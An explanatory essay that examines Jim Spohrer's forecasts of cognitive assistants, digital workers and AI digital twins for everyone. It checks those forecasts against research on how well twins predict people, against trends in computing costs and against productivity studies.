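# Jim Spohrer's vision of cognitive assistants and digital twins for everyone

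## What does Jim Spohrer say is coming, and how did he arrive at it?

Jim Spohrer is a retired American technology executive who worked at Apple and IBM and helped found service science, the study of how people and organisations give and get help. Since at least 2014 he has argued that AI assistants will spread to every occupation, and he has since extended the claim to every person. He now predicts that each person will direct many digital workers, his term for AI systems that carry out tasks for a person or firm. He also predicts that each person will own an AI digital twin, a model of that person's knowledge and behaviour that is continually updated with new data and can answer or act in the person's place.

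A digital worker is useful for what it can do, which may well include things its owner can't, while a digital twin is useful only as far as it resembles its owner. Spohrer arrived at the idea of digital workers first, and he still writes about them separately. In INFORMS's *Here Come the Digital Workers!* (2025), an article advising managers, he and Haluk Demirkan, a business professor who also works at Amazon, compare them to livestock and crops. They expect employees to learn to manage a growing number of digital workers, much as farmers through history kept adding to the plants and animals that worked for them.

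### From speech recognition to service science

Spohrer worked on speech recognition at the company Verbex, earned a doctorate in AI at Yale and then joined Apple, where he worked on technology for learning. In *Jim Spohrer Dossier* (2020), he lists a $6.15 million grant from 1994 for software tools to build teaching programs. He was the principal investigator, and his partners were several universities and a publisher. He says he included the grant to show how long he has cared about people's skills.

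Spohrer turned to service at IBM in 2002, when the company's revenue from services overtook its hardware and software sales combined. A colleague, Paul Maglio, asked him to lead a "human sciences" team at IBM Research. Spohrer advised naming it Service Research and aligning it with the part of IBM that sold services. So the field began, at least inside IBM, with the commercial question of what a research laboratory could do for a company that now earned most of its money by helping other organisations run things. Spohrer led the research group until 2009, then IBM's university programmes, and from 2017 a group working on open-source AI. Since retiring in 2021, he has remained on the board of the International Society of Service Innovation Professionals (ISSIP), a non-profit he co-founded.

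Spohrer defines service as the application of resources, such as knowledge, for the benefit of another, which covers far more than restaurants and call centres. In *Service in the humanity-centered AI era*, Spohrer (2023) counts one's own future self and future generations among the others. Service science studies how people, firms, universities and governments serve one another and how they could do it better. He calls these parties responsible actors, meaning persons or organisations with legal rights and duties whom others can hold to account. Legal status matters to the theory because, as Spohrer, Siddike and Kohda write in *Rebuilding Evolution* (2017), people create value together only where there is trust, and trust rests on rights and responsibilities backed by fines, lost access to resources and damaged reputations.

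An AI system doesn't fit that description, since nobody can fine it or take away its rights. It is one of the resources that actors apply. A service scientist asks what a machine lets people and organisations do for each other, which is why Spohrer prefers to talk about intelligence augmentation (IA), the use of machines to make people more capable rather than replace them. He finds two other views too narrow. Economists tend to see service as a sector whose productivity automation should raise, and computer scientists see it as something that runs on a machine.

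The definitions alone don't fully support his conclusion, though, because a firm is also a responsible actor. If a firm uses AI to give better service with half the staff, AI has augmented that firm in Spohrer's sense.

Augmentation is an older idea than service science. In his blog post *A Very Brief History of Cognitive Assistants*, Spohrer traces the vision to the Memex, a machine for linked documents that Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945, and to Doug Engelbart's work of 1962. Spohrer and Engelbart published a paper together in 2004.

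In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His example was an architect working at a three-foot-square screen with a computer that Engelbart called the "clerk". The architect enters floor slabs and walls, and the clerk redraws the building. He asks about glare, and the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart also insisted that the system to improve included the person's language, working methods and training as well as the machine. This is an obvious precedent for Spohrer's constant emphasis on upskilling, by which he mostly means learning to use AI.

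### An assistant for every occupation

*Cognitive Systems For Every Occupation* (Spohrer, 2014), an unpolished draft dated May 2014, also begins with an architect. This may be a nod to Engelbart, or Spohrer may simply have taken the example from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue of jobs, where the architect's code, 001.061-010, presumably puts it near the front. The entry lists the architect's tasks: consulting the client, planning the layout, preparing scale drawings, obtaining bids, and inspecting the site during construction.

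The catalogue is useful to Spohrer because it turns "all work" into a finite list of written descriptions. Someone who wants to build an assistant for every occupation can go down the list and ask whether a machine could help with each task. Spohrer adds an idea from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, that each profession has jurisdiction over certain kinds of problem and compiles its own body of knowledge. Software can ingest that knowledge once somebody has written it down. In an appendix, Spohrer describes professional certification as a reading comprehension test on a very long passage, about one or two dozen books.

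That is a bold simplification, and the architect's entry doesn't fit it well. Architects also represent clients in negotiations with builders and walk around half-finished sites, which takes more than having read the books. But Spohrer was proposing something modeled on an executive assistant, not a machine architect.

Spohrer writes that anyone who has had a great assistant knows how much better work goes. The assistant finds the presentation from three years ago, gathers comments on a draft, checks that the annual report meets the rules, and leaves the boss more time to think. Hardly anyone has had such help, and most people in history have done all this work themselves, with favours from colleagues, friends and family. Spohrer proposes to make this scarce and expensive help ordinary. By his standard, a good assistant gets the person to adopt better habits, as a coach would, whereas one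 who merely covers for a disorganised boss creates what he calls "debilitating dependency".

Spohrer used "cog" as short for "cognitive assistant", meaning software that learns, converses in ordinary language and helps a person do a job. He required a cog to have three capabilities.

- **Learning.** The assistant has to improve with experience as well as remember the past.
- **Language.** People should be able to deal with it in writing at a minimum, and ideally in speech, with tone, gesture and facial expression.
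- **Levels.** It has to weigh alternatives and tell its user how confident it is in each.

The example was Watson, the IBM system that beat the two most successful players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had learned from past right and wrong responses and could handle clues on an encyclopedic range of topics, and the audience could see its confidence in its candidate answers. Spohrer was struck that no single person at IBM could have beaten those players, which meant a cog could do things its own developers could not.

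Spohrer applies this test strictly in *A Very Brief History of Cognitive Assistants*. He gives Apple's Siri credit for language but little for learning or levels. He considers WolframAlpha, which computes answers to questions asked in plain English, still a "good tool" on its way to becoming an assistant, because it returns one answer or none and its users can't teach it. Even the quiz-playing Watson would qualify only if someone packaged it to help a person play.

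Spohrer's 2014 explanation of why cogs had become feasible has held up less well. He credited Linked Data, a way of connecting facts across web pages so that software can follow the links. He observed that most *Jeopardy!* answers were one link away from the words in the clue, or at most three to five. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text without anyone laying out the links, later replaced Linked Data in that role. By 2023 he was writing about ChatGPT instead, but his goal was the same.

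IBM set up an organisation to pursue the plan. In *Introducing the Cognitive Systems Institute Group*, Spohrer (2015) describes it as an initiative of the university programmes he directed. Its mission was to augment and scale human expertise through "cognitive assistants for all occupations in smart service systems". "All" meant about 1,000 occupations, roughly the number in O*NET, the online successor to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles.

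Nobody was going to build 1,000 assistants from scratch. The blog post *Some articles relevant to building bio-inspired design cognitive assistants* shows part of how Spohrer approached the problem. He searched O*NET for common verbs and found "manage" in 715 occupation descriptions, "communicate" in 428, "design" in 415 and "collaborate" in 253. Components for a few such activities might therefore serve many jobs. How well this works depends on how similar the activities are from one job to another. Managing a forest and managing a hotel, for example, may have little in common, and a keyword count doesn't measure that.

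The group depended on volunteers from outside IBM. At a symposium in November 2014, Stein and Spohrer (2014) sought collaborators with a slide headed "Help Wanted" in *AAAI Talk on Cognitive Computing*. People who responded could join a LinkedIn group, and *It is easy to get involved in CSIG*, a notice on Spohrer's blog, also pointed them to courses taught with Watson and to Watson services on IBM's cloud. The research programme was also a sales channel, which doesn't affect whether the idea is right but helps explain why IBM's product is repeatedly presented as proof that cogs were possible.

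### From occupations to persons

By 2022 the government's list of occupations was less central to Spohrer's plan, which now included customers as well as workers. In *Service in the AI Era* (2022), Spohrer, Maglio and colleagues predict that every economic actor will have an AI "capability booster". They write the pairing as X+AI, where X can be an employee, a customer, a teacher, a learner or an entire firm. They expect tools to spread from one X to another. For example, software that an employer gives to staff may end up with customers, who then serve themselves.

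The book divides the history of AI into an automation camp, which wanted machines that could pass for people, and an augmentation camp, which wanted to help people solve harder problems with machines. It treats the two as aspects of the same thing, since both can improve service. It also loosens the distinction between actor and resource, suggesting that AI may eventually enable "virtual humans (of a sort)" who can take responsibility for what they do. Some AI systems would then no longer be mere resources under Spohrer's own definition. The book's description presents digital twins, along with human-level AI, as something that would make better service possible for everyone.

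Spohrer gave digital twins their own section in the 2023 article. The idea comes from manufacturing, where engineers use a digital twin of a machine to predict its future condition. He defines a digital twin as a synchronised, interactive model of a thing that holds its current state and history and can make predictions about it. Applying this definition to people, he argues that social media companies and online retailers already build something like twins of their users to predict what they will want, and that this threatens privacy. He leaves it to responsible actors to learn how to build twins of people ethically.

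A year later, Spohrer (2024) focused entirely on the twin in *AI Digital Twins of People*. He asks readers whether they want an AI twin of themselves in the world and goes through four answers. He imagines Joseph Weizenbaum answering "never". Weizenbaum wrote the early chatbot Eliza, taught Spohrer at MIT in the 1970s and came to distrust the ways people used computers. Anyone who has watched a stranger clone their face and voice answers "not without my permission". Some people are unsure. Spohrer himself answers "yes, absolutely".

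His reason is that he gets more requests to write, speak and mentor than he can accept, and he dislikes refusing friends, so a twin could take on some of them. He also has a broader complaint about language, which he compares to people pushing words at each other through a straw. He hopes that twins that model their owners' colleagues could rehearse vast numbers of conversations and tell their owners which few are worth having in person.

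The executive assistant he described in 2014 works for its boss, who gets the benefit, whereas the twin in the essay mostly deals with other people, who want some of its owner's time and get the model instead. The essay's twin "in some ways knows you better than you know yourself", and the 2017 paper predicted almost the same thing by 2035 for what it called a cognitive mediator. The twin looks like that mediator under a new name, with the added job of standing in for its owner.

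### The talk, and the forecast of 100 digital workers

Most people probably encounter these ideas in a lecture. Spohrer has put more than 300 presentations online and writes that he does not turn down opportunities to speak with students. He has also spoken to groups of retired men. The talk he keeps giving has three parts, "solving AI", "solving IA" and "solving all problems". They follow the order in which he expects things to happen. Capable machines come first, then people who are more capable because they have them, then solutions to whatever problems those people decide to address. The last title overstates his view, or at least the view he and Demirkan gave in the INFORMS article, where they concede that solutions can create new problems.

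He also routinely asks audiences what they would do if they had 100 skilled workers. The question suits a mixed audience because students and pensioners alike can answer it, and it gets people thinking like employers. It also rests on the assumption that the workers would follow their orders. In a comment under *AI Digital Twins of People*, Spohrer reports that the use for digital twins audiences suggested most was talking with famous people from history.

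In the INFORMS article, Spohrer and Demirkan write that "many engineers predict" that each person may have 100 digital workers by 2055. They cite the 2017 paper, in which Spohrer and colleagues write that "engineers predict" nearly everyone will have 100 cognitive assistants by 2055. That paper cites a 2016 book chapter by Spohrer. The figure accompanying the passage comes from a keynote he gave the same year to Engineers for a Sustainable World.

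Judging by the citations, the forecast is Spohrer's own. Neither publication names an engineer who made it, reports a survey or shows how anyone arrived at 100 rather than 10 or 1,000. The INFORMS article includes a projection of the falling cost of computing power, which is a reason to expect digital workers to get cheaper but isn't evidence of how many a person would want. The wording also changed from "engineers" to "many engineers" and from "has" to "may have".

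## How would an assistant become a digital twin of a person, and how close is that?

Spohrer expects AI systems to move through five roles: tool, assistant, collaborator, coach and mediator. He and Demirkan give that order in the INFORMS article, where they also expect people eventually to trust such systems with routine dealings with others. According to his November 2025 slides, a system needs more models as it moves up through the roles, up to a total of four: models of the task and its world, of itself, of its user, and of institutions and trust.

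In *AI Digital Twins of People*, Spohrer suggests that students could rehearse job interviews. The table below uses one student's interview to illustrate how the five roles differ.

| Role | What it might do for the student | What it has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Looks up the employer and lists likely questions | The job and the industry |
| Assistant | Drafts answers from her CV and flags the ones it is unsure about | Its own limits as well |
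| Collaborator | Works out with her which of her experiences fits each question | Her history and aims as well |
| Coach | Runs mock interviews and notices that she always undersells the project she led | Habits she can't see herself, and what employers expect |
| Mediator | Settles with the employer's own system what the meeting will cover, and passes on only what she allows | Both sides' rules and reputations, and what each will believe |

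The twin develops from the third model, which represents the user. A tool doesn't need this model, but a coach must be able to predict the student's behavior, at least in interviews, to tell where she will stumble. If the same model starts answering the employer's questions for her, it is acting as her twin. Mistakes are then more serious, because the employer may never find out that the twin's answer was wrong, whereas the student can ignore a coach's bad advice.

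Products haven't arrived in Spohrer's order. *Harvard among universities using AI clones of professors* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an eight-week, $699 bootcamp where founders practise investor pitches, sales calls and board meetings on AI versions of Harvard Business School instructors. This is coaching, and a system can provide some of it with almost no information about the individual founder. The five roles probably work better as a scale of how well a system can do a job than as a timetable.

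### What counts as a twin

Spohrer's 2023 definition requires a digital twin to stay synchronised with the real thing, which is a demanding requirement for a model of a person. His example in *AI Digital Twins of People* is an aircraft engine that continually sends readings to its twin, so an engineer can see the engine's past, present and projected condition on one dashboard.

A simulation lacks that link. A flight simulator behaves like a certain type of aircraft and doesn't need data on where any particular aircraft is. An AI clone, in Spohrer's usage, copies someone's voice and perhaps their appearance. He considers a deepfake much the same thing, though people tend to use that word for copies of celebrities, politicians and historical figures. Even a completely convincing clone may contain no information about what the person did that morning.

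Medicine and sport have their own "human digital twins", which track a person's weight, food, exercise and heart rate. These are kept up to date as the person changes, but they model the body and aren't used for tasks such as giving a lecture. Spohrer wants one system to combine the medical twin's continuous data with the clone's ability to converse. Coll (2025), in *Towards the Digital Me*, similarly aims for a virtual twin sibling that looks, sounds, talks and behaves like the person it represents.

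Spohrer's colleagues at ISSIP use the AI twin of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, as their example for newcomers. Hoffman (2024), in *Reid Hoffman meets his AI twin*, lists its parts: a video avatar from one company, a synthetic voice from another, and a custom chatbot that determines its responses. The avatar and voice alone make a clone, so anything that would make it a twin has to be in the chatbot. A chatbot working from a fixed collection of Hoffman's words would fall out of date as soon as he changed his mind.

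### Favours, rehearsals and "640x"

Spohrer wants the twin mainly for favours he has no time to do himself. He thinks his friends might not prefer him to the twin, because he has off days when he is getting over a cold or thinking about something else. He was 68 when he wrote the essay, and he expects many of his friends to outlive him. He thinks a few might like to keep a version of him to ask for help.

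Neither reply fits his definition well. A twin kept faithfully in sync with him would have a cold when he did. After his death, the twin would have nothing to synchronise with and would become an archive that people could talk to. It might be a very good one, and his friends might not care about the difference, but what he describes here is closer to an edited portrait than to the digital twin of an engine.

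The second use is rehearsal. Spohrer's twin would contain small twins of everyone he knows. He imagines the twins running through "a trillion possible conversations" before a meeting and selecting the best few.

The problem is in selecting conversations, because the small twins will be wrong about people in some ways, and searching through a trillion conversations is a very good way to find those errors. If the model of a colleague agrees to anything that mentions sustainability, the highest-ranked conversations will all mention sustainability, and the real colleague will be puzzled. More searching makes this worse unless the models also improve.

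Spohrer suggested a partial remedy while answering questions from a lecture audience in late 2023, in an exchange posted on his blog. He imagined sending someone a prediction of how they would respond to a request and inviting their digital twin to check it and suggest improvements. That would catch many errors, provided their twin predicts its owner's responses more accurately than Spohrer's twin does.

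He also writes that twins could make learning, performance and communication "640x faster". His essay gives no calculation for the number, only a pointer to a slide from one of his talks. He treats a hundred words a minute as the present limit, so 640 times faster would be 64,000 words a minute, about a short novel, which is more than anyone can take in. The twins would have to communicate with each other and give their owners a digest. The people themselves wouldn't be communicating 640 times faster, so the number is best read as meaning "enormously". The digests could still save them a great deal of time, depending on how well the twins chose what to include.

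### The obstacles he names himself

Spohrer acknowledges that nobody can fully build such a twin yet. He gives two main reasons and adds a third about current AI.

The first is the complexity of a person's surroundings. He refers readers to a passage by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, about an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks complicated mostly because the beach is complicated. By the same reasoning, a perfect copy of someone's habits and opinions couldn't predict what they will do on a given day without information about what they will encounter that day.

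Keeping the twin up to date is harder still. Spohrer calls this the "reality update problem", and complains that he changes faster than he can build a good model of himself. He thinks the smartphone may become the sensor that solves it, since people keep it within reach day and night. A phone is good at recording where its owner went and whom they messaged. It is much less likely to detect that a book changed the owner's mind, which matters more if the twin is supposed to give advice. Spohrer plans to tell the twin what he is reading, which helps, but means he has to keep updating it himself.

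The third obstacle is that language models produce plausible statements that are false. He imagines a version of a person that "babbles high probability things" in that person's manner, with nobody checking them. This fault is worse in a twin than in an ordinary chatbot. A reader can check a doubtful claim about tax law elsewhere, but the twin exists because Spohrer is busy, and he may be the only one who can confirm what he thinks of a student's plan.

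The comments under Spohrer's essay contain a small example. Larry Hiner, a reader, asked Digital Marshall, a chatbot that answers as a leadership coach, how corporate culture affects human dignity. It replied in two paragraphs that good cultures benefit people and bad ones don't. Hiner called the answer "pretty vanilla". Spohrer replied that he would be impressed if the system could support each sentence with a quotation from something Marshall had written. Hiner then asked the chatbot for citations. It still gave no quotations, but it named two sections of its source material and recounted an incident in which an executive threw an orange juice container at a colleague, details that a reader could check.

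Spohrer's standard is sensible for a twin of an author, but it works only for questions the author has already answered in writing. People who ask for mentoring usually want to know about their own case.

In his 2023 article, Spohrer also estimated that a human brain performs a billion billion calculations a second on about 20 watts, and that supercomputers of that speed need a million times more power. That difference matters if a twin has to reproduce a brain's worth of computation, but existing twins don't attempt to. They use a shared language model with some information about one person, and run only when somebody asks a question.

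### Version 1, and what came after it

In April 2024 Spohrer hoped to have a rudimentary twin by the time he turned 70, in 2026, to handle writing, speaking and mentoring. He planned to feed it more than 100 publications and 300 presentations, along with videos, over a decade of blog posts and his social media. In the late-2023 answers, he says he was already using chatbots to research and design the twin, including Anthropic's Claude because it accepted PDF files. He also tells one questioner that uploading a CV and asking for a summary is the beginning of a twin.

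ISSIP's *2024 Collab AI Digital Twins* (2024) credits a team of six students at San José State University with "AI Digital Twin (version 1)" of Spohrer. It is an avatar made with HeyGen, a commercial video tool, from three minutes of training data. The avatar appears in a short recording and a longer one with slides, and the team also produced the talk and its questions and answers in French. Teams at Penn State and the University of Washington Tacoma also worked on digital twins, and the Tacoma students drew up principles for evaluating such systems responsibly.

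Three minutes of data was evidently enough to produce a presentable avatar of Spohrer, but it can't have contained much of what he knows, and a recording can't handle a new request. In the essay's terms, version 1 is a clone. It does only one of the three jobs he had in mind, speaking, and only when someone has decided beforehand what the avatar will say.

The president of San José State, Cynthia Teniente-Matson, has an avatar with a similarly limited job. In an interview with SJSU, she lists its tasks as sharing campus news on social media, promoting the university's AI work to industry partners and introducing it to prospective students. A clone is enough for these tasks because they are all announcements.

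By 2026 the student projects had moved to another topic. ISSIP's *2026 Spring AICollab Student CEOs* (2026) covers teams that developed ideas for start-ups, and lists Spohrer as client and mentor at Penn State and Tacoma. It does not mention a twin. ISSIP gave the teams two advice videos and a prompt to paste into a chatbot as a template for their white papers. It revised the prompt from version 11 to version 16 between 4 and 22 February. There is no public sign of a twin that writes, speaks or mentors in Spohrer's place in 2026, the year he had set for it, though he may have a private system. The versioned prompt provides some of the same benefit with much less trouble, because it gives many students the same advice at once and does not have to reproduce how Spohrer thinks.

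### Sounding like someone and predicting them

Other people's personal AIs have gone further in conversation. A journalist at Fast Company interviewed the chatbot of Sam Kececi, a former Amazon engineer, about his career and his views on privacy before meeting him. According to Fast Company Middle East's *I met my AI twin—and now I’m in an existential crisis*, Kececi designed the chatbot to recall his memories, mimic his personality and share his opinions. An interview like that can test whether the answers are convincing, but not whether Kececi would have given the same ones.

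Imitating a person's manner and predicting their choices are separate abilities. Manner shows in nearly everything a person writes, so a language model can pick it up from a modest sample. A choice depends on circumstances that may never have come up before, and a person makes each choice only once or a few times. To test whether a twin can predict choices, researchers have to ask the person and the model the same new questions and compare their answers.

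Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated individual people from interviews in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, as that person would. The participants also took the survey twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, and the model matched their answers about 69% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 85% accuracy is the model's rate divided by the participants' own.

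However, a model given only a few demographic facts about each person scored 71% on the same scale. Much of the performance therefore came from demographic information. The interviews improved predictions of attitudes and personality, but they gave no clear advantage over the demographic facts in economic games, where participants decided how to share money or whether to cooperate.

Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia built digital twins of about 2,000 Americans, using each person's answers to more than 500 questions. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), they then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins reproduced individual answers with 75% accuracy, but twins built from demographics alone did just as well. The correlation between a twin's answers and the corresponding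 person's was only about 0.2.

The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. If three-quarters of a group would accept an offer, a program that predicts "accept" for everyone is right 75% of the time without using any information about individuals. Correlation measures how well the twins' predictions match the differences between people, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of that variation. The detailed personal data did raise the correlation, so the twins had picked up something individual, but they were far from knowing someone better than that person knows themselves, which is what Spohrer hopes for.

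The twins also varied less than the people did, and performed better for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Spohrer would probably be an easier subject than most. He is highly educated, has published a great deal and repeatedly gives roughly the same talk, so a system with access to that material could very likely answer a student's question about service science much as he would. His published work would be less useful for predicting which of two students he would agree to mentor. The small twins of his colleagues, on which the rehearsals depend, would usually have less information to draw on than the Columbia twins had.

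Language models have improved a lot since these studies, but it's unclear how much that helps, because even a more capable model can't use facts about a person that nobody has recorded.

### The dates he has given

Spohrer regards episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past, as the basis of individual identity, and he recommends AI researcher Roger Schank's book *Dynamic Memory* on the subject. A digital twin would need some version of episodic memory. On a 2017 slide, Spohrer expected AI to have it by 2021. In their 2025 INFORMS article, he and Demirkan state that no system has it yet and expect a "humanlike" version by 2035.

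The added word "humanlike" may cause part of the slippage. Software can store and retrieve past conversations, and Kececi's company, Sentience, sells "the digital version of you, but with perfect memory". Perfect memory would be good in an assistant, but it is odd in a twin, because the person being copied forgets things, and what they have forgotten affects what they will do.

His late-2023 forecast that a company would offer people a twin before 2026 was more accurate. Axios' *Hollywood duo wants you to own your AI self* (2025) reports the June 2025 launch of 2wai, an app whose makers promise that anyone can clone themselves in under three minutes. The forecast wasn't daring, since by April 2024 Spohrer was himself recommending a video on how to clone yourself in five minutes. 2wai's product, as advertised, is also closer to what he calls a clone than to a twin. He also predicted, without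 giving a date, that living without a twin would come to seem as strange as living without a smartphone, but in 2026 most people have no twin and don't find that strange.

Spohrer has been more cautious about reasoning. In his 2023 answers he put general AI, which he defined to include legal accountability, no earlier than 2035 to 2040, and his November 2025 slides describe the output of language models as "not true reasoning, just mimicry". A year later that description no longer fits mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859, so the model had no existing proof to mimic. The proof is written in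 Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Spohrer gave a more convincing account earlier, in 2023, when he told his audience that predicting the next word would never make AI truthful by itself, and that it needed an architecture that could "generate-test-and-debug". He expected AI to become reliable first in mathematical proof, then in computation and then in science. Proof-checking software provides such a test because it rejects wrong steps, however plausible they look. A personal twin has no equivalent test. Only Spohrer can judge what he would say, so he would have to read and correct the twin's answers himself, even though he wanted the twin because he was short of time.

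## Would it make people more productive and help them learn?

In his 2014 draft, Spohrer expected a good assistant to improve productivity, quality, compliance and innovativeness. The assistant would improve the first three by doing the work itself, but it would help with innovativeness only by freeing up time for people to come up with ideas. In an appendix to the draft, Stephen Hamm adds that everyone could eventually have "a combined expert tutor and cognitive assistant". He also expected assistants to notice new best practices among the professionals they served and spread them through the profession.

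By 2025 Spohrer was applying the idea to whole countries. In the INFORMS article, he and Demirkan write that governments want "upskilled citizens to grow GDP", and that employees and customers could earn more as they learn to use digital workers. Spohrer tracks a country's progress by its GDP per worker, which is its yearly output divided by its number of workers.

### Cheaper computing

Spohrer's economic argument starts with the cost of computing, which he expects to fall 1,000-fold every 20 years, or by half about every two years. He predicts that an exascale machine, which by his estimate matches the computing power of a human brain, will cost $1,000 around 2060. A petascale machine, which is a thousand times slower, would reach that price in 2040. At such prices nearly everyone could afford digital workers, and he expects GDP per worker to rise as a result.

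Whether 2040 is a good date depends on how precise the calculations have to be. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999, can do more calculations per second when it uses fewer bits to store each number. The table starts with the card's speed at three levels of precision and applies Spohrer's rate of improvement from 2025.

| Precision | Calculations per second | Petascale for about $1,000 |
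| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 0.9 trillion | 2045 |
| 32-bit | 56 trillion | 2033 |
| 4-bit | 900 trillion | 2025 |

The usual ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, and by that standard Spohrer is slightly optimistic. Language models can run on much coarser numbers, often with little loss of quality, so for his purpose he is about 15 years too pessimistic. (Nvidia advertises twice the 4-bit speed in the table, but its figure assumes that the card can skip half of the numbers.)

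People also don't have to wait for a $1,000 brain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models overall.

The cost of computing is a poor guide to the cost of AI because software improves too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold fall takes less than three years, compared with Spohrer's 20.

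The two rates are compatible because they measure different things. Spohrer's is for the cost of a calculation, and Roodman and Bye's is for the cost of a result, which may need far fewer calculations once someone has built a better model. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, about 725 times less, and chip prices didn't fall that much. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI costs fall six times as fast as computing costs, which implies that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year. Spohrer's rate works out at 1.4, so it is about right for hardware.

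The 13-fold rate is not constant over time or across tests. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, possibly because companies can briefly charge a premium, and two years later the rate is below five-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.2-fold for another. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve it, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

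### Output per worker

The last step in Spohrer's argument links cheap computing to output. He gives US GDP per worker as $10,000 in 1960, $33,000 in 1980, $78,000 in 2000 and $151,000 in 2020. Percentage growth slows from one 20-year period to the next, while the cost of computing falls 1,000-fold in each, which seems to weaken the argument.

However, these figures aren't adjusted for inflation. Dividing 1960 US output, about $540 billion in that year's dollars, by about 54 million payroll jobs gives Spohrer's $10,000. The table converts his figures to 2020 dollars using the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the country produces.

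| Year | Spohrer's figure | Growth over 20 years | In 2020 dollars | Growth over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | $10,000 | | $68,000 | |
| 1980 | $33,000 | 3.3-fold | $88,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 2000 | $78,000 | 2.4-fold | $113,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 2020 | $151,000 | 1.9-fold | $151,000 | 1.3-fold |

Inflation explains the slowdown. Real output per worker grew by around 30% in each period, which is the steady growth that Spohrer's argument needs, but it is small. At his rate, computing became a billion times cheaper between 1960 and 2020, while output per worker slightly more than doubled. If the next 1,000-fold fall in the cost of computing raises output as much as the earlier ones did, American workers will produce about 30% more in 2040 than in 2020, or 1.3% more each year.

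Even that assumes computing caused the growth. Anything else that changed steadily over those 60 years would fit the figures just as well, and output per worker was already rising before businesses had computers.

GDP per worker is also an odd measure of how capable people are, because it can rise when people lose their jobs. In 2020 the pandemic cut US output by about 2% and payroll jobs by about 6%. Output per worker rose because jobs fell more than output did, not because workers had better tools.

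### What happened at work

Experiments inside companies are better evidence of how an assistant affects its users. Spohrer cites one at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. In the published version, 791 professionals spent a working day developing new product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

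People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* reports that AI improved individuals' proposals by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average proposal to about the 64th percentile. AI also supplied some of the knowledge a partner would have brought. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals.

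This is good evidence that AI improves quality and innovativeness, at least early in a project. But the evaluators judged proposals, which may never become products. AI helped mainly with producing better ideas and less with choosing among them, which is a poor sign for Spohrer's rehearsals because they depend on choosing well.

Longer-term evidence comes from software, where AI tools are most advanced. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted into the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the company reached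 its target in the tenth month.

Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the increase came gradually as they used it more. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

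The gradual part looks like the upskilling Spohrer hopes for. But the developers were also getting better models during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't cleanly separate the effect of practice from that of the models.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The strain fell on reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, and the share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise.

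The company's AI bill also rose, even though the cost of a given level of performance was falling quickly. Monthly spending on one coding tool went from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company set no limits on use, which is one reason He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than an average.

More code is useful only if it ends up in something people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analysed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

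Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that having more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If code and human effort count equally towards a release, doubling the code while people work as before raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. Their full model repeats this relationship at several stages, from writing code to releasing the product.

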